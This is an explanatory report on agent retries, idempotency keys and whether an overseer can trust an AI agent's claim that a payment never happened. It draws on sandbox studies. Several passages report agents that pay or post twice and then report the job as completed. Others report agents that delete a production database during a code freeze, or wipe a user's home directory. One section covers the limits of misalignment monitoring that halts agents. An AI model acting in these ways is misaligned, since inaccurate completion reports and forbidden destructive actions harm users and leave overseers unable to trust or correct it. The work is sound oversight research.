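Without a key, as Li proved, no amount of checking protects against late requests unless the agent knows a limit on the delay. Li's companion result shows that keys remove the problem. It makes three assumptions about the service:

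- It executes each key at most once.
- It returns the original result to repeats.
- If something interrupts a batch of actions, a repeat with the same key resumes the batch where it stopped.

Under these assumptions, if a harness repeats a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, the effect occurs exactly once, whatever happened to the first attempt.

The proof that invoice 118 is paid exactly once has two parts. It is paid at most once because the service executes each key at most once, and every request carries the same key, whether it is the delayed original, a copy made by the network or a repeat from the harness. It is paid at least once because the harness stops only when it receives an acknowledgement, which the service sends only after making the payment.

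The table applies the proof to each outcome Li considers. The harness sends its repeat at 12:04, as in the earlier example.

| What happened to the first request | What the repeat does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | It makes the payment | One payment |
| It paid, and the reply went missing | It retrieves the stored result | One payment |
| It is late and lands at 12:10 | It pays at 12:04, and the original then changes nothing | One payment |
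| The network delivered it twice | It retrieves the stored result, since only one copy paid | One payment |
| It was a batch for invoices 117 and 118 and stopped after 117 | It resumes the batch and pays 118 | One payment for each invoice |

At 12:04 the harness still cannot distinguish a late request from a lost one, but the key makes the same action correct in both cases.

The proof assumes that a repeated request eventually gets through and that its reply comes back. If the network stays down, the only guarantee is that at most one payment was made. The acknowledgement must also confirm a payment. A service may store a refusal, such as one for lack of funds, and return it to every repeated request, so the harness can receive an answer even though the supplier hasn't been paid.

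In Li's sandbox, agents repeated a late request with its original key 432 times, and none caused a duplicate. Li built the simulated services to satisfy the proof's assumptions, so this result confirms that the simulation behaves as the proof predicts but isn't evidence that real services satisfy those assumptions.

### How the guarantee fails

An idempotency key protects a payment only if every attempt includes it. In 56 of Li's cases, the agent sent the first request without a key and repeated it after the timeout. When the delayed original arrived, the service could not match it to the repeat, and 68% of these cases ended in a duplicate. The agent has even less chance to correct the omission when the network delivers one request twice, because it sees an ordinary success and has no reason to act. The key therefore has to be on the request from the start.

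Changing the key also causes duplicates. This happened in two further cases where the agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Li suggests that the harness assign one fixed key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a repeat.

Software that computes idempotency keys automatically can get them wrong too. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its inputs and the time window in which it occurs. Their software reuses the key for its own retries. But if the agent made a new request for the same payment in a later window, the key would be different and the service could pay again.

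Leaving out the time creates the opposite risk. Suppose the company owes a supplier 480 dollars on each of two invoices, and the key's inputs don't include the invoice number. Both payments then get the same key. The service returns the old receipt for the second request and pays nothing, so the agent reports a payment that never happened.

An agent may also repeat a request with the original key but different details, perhaps because the model rewrote the payment note. Stripe has returned an error in such cases since the change announced in *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). The error prevents a second payment, but it doesn't show whether the original payment went through. If the agent then gets around the error by choosing a new key, it loses the protection against paying twice.

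Keys also expire. Stripe can delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which a request with that key counts as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for the company's billing service. If the request for invoice 118 times out on Friday and someone restarts the agent on Monday, the agent can pay the invoice twice even if it sends the original key.

Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, calculates how long a key has to last. The calculation concerns a program that processes a stream of payments and periodically saves a checkpoint, a record of how far it has got. After a crash, the program returns to its last checkpoint and processes everything since then again. The longest time that can pass between the two occasions on which it processes the same payment is

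*H* = *c* + *p* + *d* + *r* + *b*(*d* + *r*) + *s*.

Here *c* is the interval between checkpoints, *p* is the minimum pause between them, *d* is the longest expected outage and *r* is the restart delay. Clearing the backlog from the outage also takes *b* times as long as the outage and restart together. The longest a record can take to arrive from its source is *s*. If the service keeps its keys for less than *H*, a repeat can cause a second payment.

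In Sharma's worked example, the program saves a checkpoint every minute, restarts after 30 seconds and may be down for 45 minutes. With *b* set to 1, *H* is about an hour and a half. A 24-hour key lasts long enough, but a 30-minute key would not. People who review one file at a time can easily miss a key that expires too soon, because the key's lifetime is in the service's documentation, the checkpoint interval is in a configuration file, and the expected outage is in the staff operating instructions or not written down at all.

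Sharma tested the prediction with a real Kafka server, a payment program that the test killed and restarted, and a local stand-in for the payment company. The stand-in deleted keys after 30 seconds. In six of the sixteen scenarios, the repeated request arrived after the stand-in had deleted the key, so it charged twice. When the stand-in kept its keys for long enough, the same six scenarios produced one charge each, so the short key lifetime caused the double charges. In six other scenarios, the program sent no key, sent a new key each time or otherwise left the payment unprotected, and the stand-in charged twice however long it kept its keys.

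Routine testing often misses faults of this kind. In Sharma's collection of payment programs, simulating outages of up to five minutes would reveal 15% of the timing faults, and revealing all of them would require outages of up to 12 hours. Sharma generated the collection for the study, so these figures do not show how common the faults are among real companies.

A guarantee can fail even when the caller does everything right. Retinraj describes a service that checks each arriving request for a finished payment under the same key, but does not reserve the key while a request is in progress. Applied to invoice 118, this could happen:

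| Time | Original request | Repeat with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The service finds no finished payment under the key and leaves the request waiting | Not yet sent |
| 12:04 | Still waiting | The service again finds no finished payment, and pays 480 dollars |
| 12:10 | The service pays another 480 dollars without checking the key again | Already finished |

Li's proof does not apply to this service, because the service can execute the same key twice. Retinraj simulated every sequence of up to four calls and found that repeats with the original key never caused a duplicate if the service reserved keys, but that a single repeat was enough to cause one if it didn't. A service that runs on several machines could have the same flaw if each machine checked only its own list of keys.

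Retinraj built the flawed service for the test and does not estimate how many real services work this way. Agents occasionally send the kind of repeat request that would expose the flaw. In 6 of 1,296 runs in which the first request was still in progress, the agent tried to resend it after the service had reported that status.

### What an overseer can conclude

Suppose none of these failures occurs. The harness repeats the request for invoice 118 with the same key and gets a receipt. The supplier has received 480 dollars once, and anyone who wanted the invoice paid no longer needs to know what happened on the first attempt.

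Suppose the company discovers after the timeout that invoice 118 is a forgery, and the overseer wants to know whether any money has left the account. Repeating the request would be a serious mistake. A keyed retry removes uncertainty about the number of payments by ensuring that there is exactly one, so if the first attempt did not go through, the retry would pay the forged invoice.

The definition of idempotence has the same limitation. The equation *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) compares doing something twice with doing it once, but checking the agent's report that no payment was made requires comparing doing it once with not doing it at all.

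The delivery guarantees don't support that report either. An at-most-once guarantee rules out a second payment but not a first. At-least-once and exactly-once guarantees, if they cover the payment itself, count against the report because they mean the payment will eventually go through. An overseer told that a company's payment system is "exactly once" should be more worried about a forged invoice, since the system may retry until the invoice is paid.

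If the harness sends four requests with the same idempotency key, the overseer has at most one payment to look for instead of four, and can search for it by that key. But if the search finds nothing at 12:05, the original request could still result in a payment at 12:10.

The protection also covers only requests to the service that stores the key, so it does not extend to a bank transfer. Before paying a genuine invoice 118 by bank transfer, the overseer still has to establish that the original request has not gone through and never will, for example through a confirmed cancellation under the same key or a final status from the service.

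## What answer from the service would settle it?

If the overseer searches the payment service's records for invoice 118 a minute after the timeout and the search returns "not found", the attempt may have ended without paying, may still be in progress, or may have paid without the payment being visible yet. Liu and colleagues replay each decision in their test under all three histories. Retrying without a key pays the supplier twice in the last two, and doing nothing more leaves the supplier unpaid in the first.

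### Why a correct answer can go out of date

A finished payment can be missing from a search because large services keep several copies of their data. A change reaches one copy first and the others later, and a query may read a copy that is out of date. Engineers call this eventual consistency because all the copies come to agree once changes stop. Liu and colleagues point to Amazon's documentation for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, which describes such delays. In Li's sandbox, the list of charges is always current, one social platform's list of posts runs 180 seconds behind, and another platform has no list, so no query can show whether a post went out there.

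A commit can land even after an accurate reading of the ledger, so removing the delay would not be enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a query's authority and its finality as separate properties in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. An authoritative query reports the true current state, but only a final answer rules out a later change.

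Database programmers have the same problem. *Using Transaction Guard*, a chapter in an Oracle database manual, warns that after a broken connection, an ordinary query cannot settle whether a transaction went through, because the transaction "could commit immediately after that query executed". The server may still be running it, having not yet detected that the caller is gone.

### A rule for when to try again

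Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule for when a retry is justified:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

Here *a* is the proposed retry, including any key it carries, *o* is what the caller has observed, and *c* is the contract, meaning what the service guarantees about its answers and its keys. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of all histories that fit both. The rule permits a retry if either of two conditions holds:

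- The retry carries a key that protects this same operation and has not expired.
- In every history in the set, the original attempt has ended and has had no effect.

After a plain "not found", the second condition, which expresses final non-occurrence in symbols, fails, so the agent can retry only with the original key. The key doesn't protect a bank transfer, so an overseer who wants to send one needs the second condition to hold. In the simulation, a "not executed" answer from an authoritative lookup is enough to establish it. The lookup returns that answer only when the attempt has ended without effect, and it reports pending work separately.

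The set of histories must not be empty. If the service's answer contradicted the service's contract, no history would fit, and the formula would permit any retry because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Liu and colleagues require the caller to reject such an answer, and Zhu and colleagues' software stops with an error.

The rule also ignores probabilities, so a history with a one in a thousand chance blocks a retry just as a likely one does. Zhu and colleagues take a similar approach. Their software uses probabilities to choose among permitted actions, but never to permit a forbidden one. Many companies would want a less strict rule for 480 dollars owed to a regular supplier, who would probably return an overpayment.

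### What the service has to guarantee

The histories that remain possible depend on the contract. Zhu and colleagues list the contract terms that matter for recovery, and most of them are directly relevant to a report that nothing happened.

| Term | What it specifies | For invoice 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Query authority | Whether an answer reports the true state, and whether it covers current effects or the history of one attempt | A ledger search shows payments, while a lookup of the attempt could also show a request in a queue |
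| Visibility delay | How long an effect can be missing from answers | How old the ledger search may be |
| Commit bound | The longest time an accepted request can take to have its effect | When a late commit stops being possible |
| Final response | Whether a reply certifies that the attempt has settled or only that it arrived | The difference between "received" and "failed" |
| Authorisation | Whether the service checks permission when it accepts the request or when the effect commits | Whether withdrawing the agent's access stops a payment in the queue |

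The authorisation term is easy to overlook. Suppose the overseer withdraws the harness's access at 12:02, while the original request is still in the queue. If the service checked permission only when it accepted the request, the payment can still go through at 12:10. If the service checks again at payment, it will reject the request, and the withdrawal blocks every unpaid request the harness has sent. In one of Zhu and colleagues' 37 simulated cases, the service did not check permission at commitment, and the effect occurred after the permission had expired. *When AI Agents Commit* describes a related gap, in which a manager revokes an approval but the database account that makes the change still has permission to write.

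A caller cannot supply a missing term by keeping better records. When a request has no known commit bound, the software built by Zhu and colleagues marks the request and does not certify the task as complete while the marker remains. Waiting never removes the marker. In another of the 37 cases, the intended effect had occurred, but the service offered no query. The software correctly did not certify the task as complete, because the evidence was also consistent with a request that had failed or was still pending.

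### How long to wait before checking

A read-back can settle the question if the service has a commit bound and a visibility delay, and the read-back comes late enough. For example, a payment service might guarantee two of the delays in Li's sandbox as limits: 90 seconds for a request to take effect and 120 seconds for the effect to show up in searches.

| Seconds after sending | What happens or could happen |
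|---|---|
| 0 | The harness sends the request |
| 30 | The harness stops waiting |
| 90 | The last moment at which the request can pay |
| 200 | A query may show only payments made before second 80 |
| 210 | A query shows every payment made before second 90 |

An empty result at second 200 is therefore inconclusive, because a payment made at second 85 might not be visible yet. The read-back is decisive only if the query starts after second 210, the sum of the commit bound and the lag. The start time matters because an answer that arrives at second 212 may reflect a search the service ran at second 206.

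The overseer also has to know when the service's 90 seconds begin. If they begin at the timeout, a check isn't conclusive until second 240. If the harness silently repeated the request without a key at seconds 30, 60 and 90, the last attempt could trigger a payment as late as second 180, which might not be visible until second 300. An agent that knows of only one attempt would check a minute and a half too early. Zhu and colleagues give later attempts their own bound for this reason.

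The overseer can't tell from the answer whether the bound is wrong. Suppose a payment goes through at second 100 but doesn't appear in searches until second 220. A query at second 211 finds nothing, so the overseer makes the bank transfer, and the supplier ends up with 960 dollars. A bound that is too short therefore brings back the original problem, while one that is too long only makes the overseer wait. Li spread the sandbox's random delays evenly on a logarithmic scale from 40 seconds to 2 hours, so a 90-second bound would be too short for 84% of those requests, and a one-hour bound would be too short for 13%.

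Experience with a service doesn't establish a bound either. A company may have made ten thousand payments that all settled within 90 seconds, but most went through while the service was working normally, and timeouts tend to happen when it isn't. Zhu and colleagues say that watching for a finite time does not prove that a request has ended.

### Making non-occurrence final

A service doesn't need to promise a commit bound, which limits how long a request can take to commit, if it refuses the request once some condition holds.

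The simplest condition is a deadline. The harness writes "do not pay after 12:02" into the request, and the service checks this against its own clock at the moment of payment. However long the request waits in a queue, the service will not pay it after 12:02 by that clock. The overseer still has to allow for any difference between its clock and the service's, and for the lag in the ledger search. If the service checked the deadline only on arrival and then left the request in a queue for ten minutes, it could still pay after the deadline, just as a service that checks permission only at acceptance could pay after permission has been withdrawn.

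A terminal failure status, such as "declined", also settles the question if the service never moves a payment out of that status. HTTP/2, a protocol that carries web requests, provides similar guarantees at a lower level. *Request Reliability Mechanisms in HTTP/2* explains that after an error, clients of the previous version could not safely repeat a non-idempotent request because they could not tell what kind of error had occurred. An HTTP/2 server can refuse a request with a code that guarantees it did not process it. When closing a connection, the server can also send the number of the last request it might have processed, and every request with a higher number is safe to repeat.

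The draft standard forbade servers to give this guarantee unless they could ensure it was true. It also forbade them to send the refusal code once any part of a request had reached the application. Collins (2014), writing to the group drafting the standard, found this second rule odd because an application may itself be able to guarantee that it has done nothing. Neither message helps a caller who receives no reply.

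A cancellation can use up the idempotency key, so that the original request can no longer run:

1. The overseer asks the service to cancel key K.
2. If the service finds a payment under K, it returns the receipt and changes nothing.
3. If K is new, the service stores "cancelled" under it in one indivisible step and confirms.
4. If the original request arrives later, the service finds K cancelled and refuses it.

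If the original request is already in progress, the service has to stop it before any money moves or report that the outcome is not yet known. Unlike a keyed retry, cancellation ensures that if the original request has not paid a forged invoice, nothing sent under that key will. The cancellation request can time out too, but the overseer can repeat it safely.

Such a cancellation works only if the service checks the key again at the moment of payment. The flawed service that Retinraj simulated checked it only on arrival, so a request already waiting there could still trigger a payment. The service must also keep the cancelled key for longer than the original request could be delayed. A caller can't use up a Stripe key by deliberately sending an invalid request with it, because Stripe saves nothing until execution begins.

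Oracle's Transaction Guard works much like this. Each database transaction has an identifier. If the connection is lost, the program opens a new session and requests the outcome under the old identifier. If the transaction has not committed, Oracle's outcome procedure returns "false" and blocks the identifier in the same operation. If the original work then tries to commit, it fails with Oracle error *ORA-14909*. An ordinary read could not make the answer final in this way, because it does not change the state of the database.

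A fencing token can block many requests at once. Whoever controls the payment job holds a number, and each new controller gets a higher one. The ledger stores the highest number it has received and refuses any request with a lower one. If the harness's requests carry the number 7, the overseer can take number 8 and register it with the ledger. From then on, none of the harness's four attempts can pay, including any that the overseer never heard about. Requests carrying 7 can still pay until the ledger receives 8, so after registering it, the overseer must check whether any of the attempts had already paid. The ledger itself has to refuse the requests because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a caller's own journal cannot fence off a request that another company has already accepted.

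Card payments offer another way to ensure that no payment goes through, because the service often places a hold on the money before capturing it. If the agent's request only placed a hold, someone can void it to prevent a capture. The customer may still have seen a pending charge, so the system could truthfully report that no payment was made, but not that nothing happened.

### When a missing record means "no"

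In two-phase commit, a well-established database protocol, a missing record proves that nothing happened. The protocol lets several databases install or discard a transaction together. In the first phase, a coordinator asks each database whether it can commit. If it can, the database writes a "prepared" record to its disk and votes yes, after which it may no longer decide on its own. In the second phase, if every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record to its disk and then tells the databases to commit. Otherwise it tells them to abort, which means discarding the changes.

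*Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes presumed abort, a variant of two-phase commit built for an experimental IBM system. When a prepared database loses contact with the coordinator and later asks for the outcome, the coordinator answers "abort" if it has no record of the transaction.

Lampson and Lomet (1993), in *A New Presumed Commit Optimization for Two Phase Commit*, explain why this is safe. A transaction has only two possible outcomes, and the coordinator always keeps a record of the ones that committed, so any other transaction it has no record of must have aborted. Several rules make this true:

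- The coordinator writes the commit record to disk before it tells any database to commit. Otherwise a crash could erase a commit that one database had already carried out.
- It keeps that record until every database has acknowledged the outcome. Each database writes the outcome to its own disk before acknowledging, so it never needs to ask again.
- A transaction without a record cannot commit later. While the coordinator is collecting votes, it has an entry for the transaction. If it crashes before deciding, it aborts the transaction on restart, and anyone who resubmits the work gives it a new name.

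Mohan and colleagues also describe presumed commit, in which a missing record means that the transaction committed. If the coordinator crashed while collecting votes and left no record, it would abort the transaction on restart, but later tell a prepared database to commit when that database asked about the outcome. To prevent this, the coordinator records the names of the participating databases before asking any of them to prepare. A missing record can therefore mean either commit or abort, depending on which rules the system follows.

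An empty search of a payment ledger doesn't settle the question, because a queued request may have no ledger entry and still result in a payment later. A missing idempotency key doesn't settle it either, because the key may have expired.

Under presumed abort, a prepared database has to wait if it loses contact with its coordinator, and its locks can hold up other work in the meantime. Mohan and colleagues let human operators force an outcome, and suggested that they first telephone the coordinator's site to find out what it had decided. If an operator forced the wrong outcome, one database could keep its part of a transaction that another had discarded.

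### Refunds, rollbacks and stopped agents

A refund returns the company's balance to where it was, apart from any fees, so an overseer who looks only at the balance cannot distinguish a refunded payment from one that never happened. The supplier might have shipped the goods in between. Zhu and colleagues keep both the original actions and the compensations in their history of effects, and their check rejects some sequences in which an earlier step broke a requirement, even though the final state is right. They also point out that deleting a record does not retract a message that someone has already received. A refund is itself a request to an outside service, so it can time out and leave a second unknown outcome.

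A database rollback comes closer to ensuring that nothing happened, because it discards changes before they commit. But it covers only that database's own changes, so it cannot reverse a payment that an outside service has made, and neither can an aborted Kafka transaction. Zhu and colleagues note that proof of a local rollback does not establish that a remote request has ended.

Stopping the agent is even weaker evidence that nothing happened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation. The review runs while the agent works, so an action may finish before the monitor detects a problem, and halting the conversation doesn't undo it. An alert can include a field showing that the system has paused a request, but according to OpenAI, this confirms only that the system registered a block, not that execution stopped.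 A "not found" error when looking up an alert is also ambiguous, because the record may be missing, inaccessible or incomplete. Even if the agent stops immediately, it may have left a request in the payment service's queue.

### What a signature adds

A service could sign its negative answer with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could then verify that the answer came from the service and that nobody had altered it. This would help an auditor who has only the agent's copy of the answer, since the agent or its operator could otherwise have made it up.

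Even a signed "not found at 12:05" is consistent with a payment at 12:10. To support the claim about invoice 118, the service would have to identify the attempt, for example by its key, state that the attempt has had no effect, and promise to refuse it from then on, specifying how long the refusal lasts. The service could still be wrong, but if a payment under that key appeared later, the signed statement and the ledger entry together would prove the error. If the statement were unsigned, the service could deny having made it.

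Many services use a secret shared with each customer to sign the notifications they send. Such a signature can convince the customer, but it is weaker evidence for an outsider, because the customer could have produced it too.

### What real interfaces offer

Payment services offer some of these features. Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent* explains how to cancel a PaymentIntent, the object that represents one payment Stripe is to collect. After cancellation, Stripe makes no further charges for that object, and any operation on it fails. If money was on hold, Stripe releases what remains. Airwallex's *Cancellations* describes a similar way to release money from an uncaptured payment.

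A Stripe payment can be cancelled only in certain statuses, such as when it still needs confirmation or capture, and only in rare cases once processing has begun. Stripe returns an error whether the payment is already cancelled or can no longer be cancelled, so the overseer has to look up the status to find out which. The caller also needs the payment's identifier, which it may never have received if the request that timed out was the one that created the payment. A harness can avoid this by creating the payment first, saving the identifier, and confirming the payment in a separate request. If a caller has retried with the original key for 24 hours without getting a result, Stripe advises it to stop and reconcile the outcome.

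Oracle's guarantee is stronger, but administrators have to switch it on. Oracle keeps outcomes for 24 hours by default and 30 days at most. The guarantee excludes some transactions, including those in which an outside system manages the two-phase commit. It also covers only the last transaction open in the session, so an answer of "uncommitted" doesn't rule out earlier commits by the program.

Email offers much less. UT Austin's *Transactions prevent; convergence repairs* suggests giving each message a Message-ID chosen by the sender. This lets someone search for the exact message, but a copy may still arrive after a search finds nothing. The slides describe a stronger safeguard for software packages. A registry accepts each combination of name and version only once, so a blind retry produces an error instead of a duplicate, though the first release may still go through late.

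| Interface | Negative answer | Is it final? |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | The payment's status is "canceled" | Yes, for further charges by that payment object |
| Oracle | The outcome procedure returns "false" | Yes, for that transaction, while Oracle keeps the outcome |
| HTTP/2 | The server refuses the request as unprocessed | Yes, for that request, if the refusal arrives |
| Email with a chosen Message-ID | A search finds no message | No |
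| Amazon EC2 | A query does not show a new resource | No, because the answer may be out of date |

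## How reliable is an agent's own report?

When a service gives no final answer about what happened, as with email, the overseer may have little evidence besides the agent's own report. The report's accuracy depends on what the agent could observe, what it concluded, and whether it reported that conclusion correctly. Researchers can study this in simulations, where they know what happened in every run.

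### An experiment with a hidden ledger

Li ran 25,930 such episodes in the Limbo sandbox, which simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software releases. In each episode, an agent gets a routine job, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance department. The instructions nearly always require every action to happen exactly once. Usually, one request goes wrong in one of twelve ways. Some faults are plain refusals, such as a message that the service is overloaded, while others leave the outcome unknown. An ordinary program, not an AI judge, grades each episode against the sandbox's ledger of effects, which the agent cannot see.

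The study covered nine models from five companies. Most episodes used a simple harness that Li wrote, and the rest used three production harnesses. The choice of harness made little difference to the results. The table covers the six models that Li classes as frontier models, the strongest in the study.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
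| It took effect and the reply went missing | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect and the service returned an error | HTTP 500 | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When the reply to a request was lost, the frontier models nearly always checked for the request's effect, found it and left it alone. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of these episodes, and in 47% of the subset with a misleading error. When the request had never run, agents finished the task in 99% of episodes and caused duplicates in 0.6%.

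Checking before retrying fails when the original request takes effect late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. Its request timed out, so it listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and published it again. It then opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported the job as completed. The original post went out 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, so the company announced the release twice.

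The frontier models' rates on late commits ranged from 25% of episodes for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Agents that never resent the request produced exactly one effect in 99% of 84 episodes. In one of these episodes, GPT-6 Astra faced the same LinkedIn timeout and asked a human operator for help.

### Which duplicates involve a false belief

When an agent checks for a payment, finds none, and resends the request, it acts as if the original request had permanently failed. If it had stopped and written a report instead, it might well have written "No payment was made", which would have become false soon afterward when the original request went through.

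The 56% figure is therefore indirect evidence about false denials. It measures how often agents act on a mistaken belief that nothing happened, but not how often they would state that belief to an overseer. Some agents may also have sent the request again while still unsure, because they considered a missed payment worse than a duplicate one.

In redelivery, the agent receives a success message and correctly believes that it paid. It is wrong only about how many times. The duplicate rate was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models, both strong and weak, as one would expect if the models' judgement played no part. The outcome depended on whether the operation was idempotent or the request already carried a key.

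### When a check is worse than no check

In Li's experiment, agents made more mistakes when they could look up the result than when they could not. The following rates are for frontier models and non-idempotent operations, in episodes where the request took effect at least in part, whether immediately or late.

| What the service offered | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| A query that was always current | 28% |
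| A query that ran behind | 31% |
| No query at all | 13% |

When agents had no query to run, they asked the human operator for help in 87% of episodes, but when they had one, they ran it and believed the result. Even a query whose results were always up to date could mislead them, because it did not show requests still in progress.

The comparison overstates how reliable a human operator is. In the sandbox, the operator inspects the true state of each failed request and answers correctly after 15 simulated minutes. An operator at a real company may have only the same search page as the agent.

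A delay in the query causes harm separately from late commits. When a reply was lost and the agent checked before resending, duplicates followed in 13.4% of cases if the query lagged and in 0.8% if it was current. Documenting the delays helps somewhat. When Li removed the statements about them from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate in matched episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

Telling an agent that its requests will be checked can also make it less careful. Li tested a guard, software that checks whether an effect already exists before letting an identical request through, and that tells the model about this check. With the guard in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard could not detect requests in progress either.

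### Waiting, and keys on every request

Agents sometimes waited before sending a late request again, but not for long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using queries whose results lagged, and they counted the documented delay from the error instead of from when the request took effect, which they could not know.

Li then had software impose a wait before the check. The table gives the share of episodes in which four models completed the task without a duplicate. The sandbox delayed late requests by either a fixed 90 seconds or a random time of up to 2 hours.

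| Policy | Success with the 90-second delay | Success with random delays | Average length of an episode with random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every request can carry a key, and the guard attaches it | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

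Waiting works very well if the delay has a short limit that the caller knows. With the fixed delay, waiting two minutes brought success to 99% and added about one minute per episode. Waiting an hour still failed in about one episode in six when the delays were random.

In the basic sandbox, only the billing service and one social platform accept idempotency keys. When Li made every non-idempotent operation accept them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, without the guard or any other change. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redelivery.

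### What agents reported after a duplicate

In the main part of the experiment, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. Li's agents could also list any operation whose outcome they were unsure of, but in 80% of these episodes they listed none. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

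The 90% figure shows that reports seldom warn of a duplicate, but not that agents lied in all of those episodes. It includes redelivery, where the agent had no sign of a second effect. It may also include late requests that took effect only after the agent had finished, so that its report was accurate when written.

The rates also depend on the faults Li chose. The 56% figure applies only once a request is already late, so it does not show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. The services are simulated, and the jobs are mostly short and come from only twelve templates. Real agents might produce more duplicates, since people don't always ask for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% for late commits and from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back could resolve. The second increase came mostly from the weaker models.

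### How steady is an agent's judgement?

Li describes a related experiment by Shengyao Sun, *Did It Happen?* (2026), which uses pairs of matched worlds. The agent sees the same timeout in both worlds, but the request took effect in only one. When they had no status query or stable key, five models sent the request again without checking about half the time.

An agent's reading of the evidence can also change with irrelevant wording. Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, that a request had timed out and that a search had found nothing. They gave it the original idempotency key, explained that only this key would make a retry safe, and also showed it a second key. When they labelled the second key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 cases. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40, used the wrong key in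 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19.

Three more phrasings of each kind produced a similar gap, with 113 correct retries out of 120 for one kind and 27 out of 120 for the other. Not every model has this weakness, since two related models, Sol and Terra, made the right choice every time under each of the original wordings. The study covers only four software tasks and measures the models' choices rather than their reports. Still, an overseer who knows that a label can change a model's choices has reason to doubt that its reports are more consistent.

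An agent's caution on a single question also doesn't reliably predict how careful it will be over a whole job. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to claim an outcome all 128 times. In Li's longer episodes, a model with the same name caused duplicates in 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, as Liu and colleagues note, but an agent has many chances to be careless in a job with many steps.

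Software around the model can compensate for some of this. In 300 runs across two simulated tasks, all using Gemini Flash-Lite, Mansoor and colleagues compared an agent that repeated failed requests without checking the result against one whose software checked first. At the highest fault level, checking cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison favors the software, because the researchers had instructed the first agent not to check. In a separate test, software that checked and never retried did about as well as software that checked and retried if necessary.

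Zhu and colleagues tested how advice affected two small models. Each model faced 29 simulated recovery problems twice, once with only the evidence and once also with a planning program's recommended next step. In both conditions, a safety check blocked actions that the evidence did not justify. The models reached a completion that the evidence supported in 30 of 58 cases with the advice and 9 of 58 without it.

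Without the advice, 218 of the models' 399 proposals falsely claimed that the task was complete, compared with 76 of 272 with it. These figures count proposals rather than runs, and a model could repeat the same claim several times in one run. The planning program also had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which a company would rarely have for its suppliers' systems.

### Four causes of a false denial

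An agent may act even when instructed not to. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the running system. If an agent denied such a deletion, the missing database would soon show that the denial was false. An extra payment or email is easier to overlook, so an overseer relies more on the agent's denial being true.

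A false denial can arise in at least four ways.

| Cause | How it could happen with invoice 118 | Would an honest agent still deny the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness repeated the call unseen | The harness reports a refusal to the model, then resends the request by itself and pays | Yes |
| The record is missing or belongs to another agent | A second agent paid, or a summary of the run left the payment out | Yes, unless it noticed the gap |
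| The agent trusted a weak read | The ledger search ran too early and found nothing | Yes, if it took the search as final |
| The agent misstated what it knew | The agent saw a receipt and denied the payment | No |

When Li had software silently repeat failed requests, the share of episodes in which each effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software could repeat a request whose reply had been lost and duplicate its effect before the model learned of any problem. The model had made one call and could truthfully report only one. Mansoor and colleagues' software likewise settles uncertain results without notifying the model, so the model's transcript omits part of what happened. An overseer has to check the harness's records to find out how many requests were sent.

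**Missing records.** A language model knows about a run only from the text its harness gives it. In a long run, the harness may replace older text with a summary. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes how OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted emails belonging to the safety director of Meta's superintelligence group. She attributed this to a summary that had omitted her instruction to wait for approval. A summary can also omit an action the agent took, and an agent relying on it would then sincerely deny having acted.

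A similar gap arises when one agent delegates work to another. In a 2026 case from the same paper, a subagent (an agent that carries out part of another agent's job) got a folder name wrong and deleted the user's entire home directory. A main agent may know only what its subagent reports. If the subagent wrongly reports a successful clean-up, the main agent can pass on that false assurance without inventing anything.

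The late commits in Li's experiment are examples of weak reads. A misleading error can have the same effect as an empty search. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini emailed an announcement and received an HTTP 500 error. It took the error for a failure and sent the email again without checking, so the announcement went out twice. It then reported that the task was complete.

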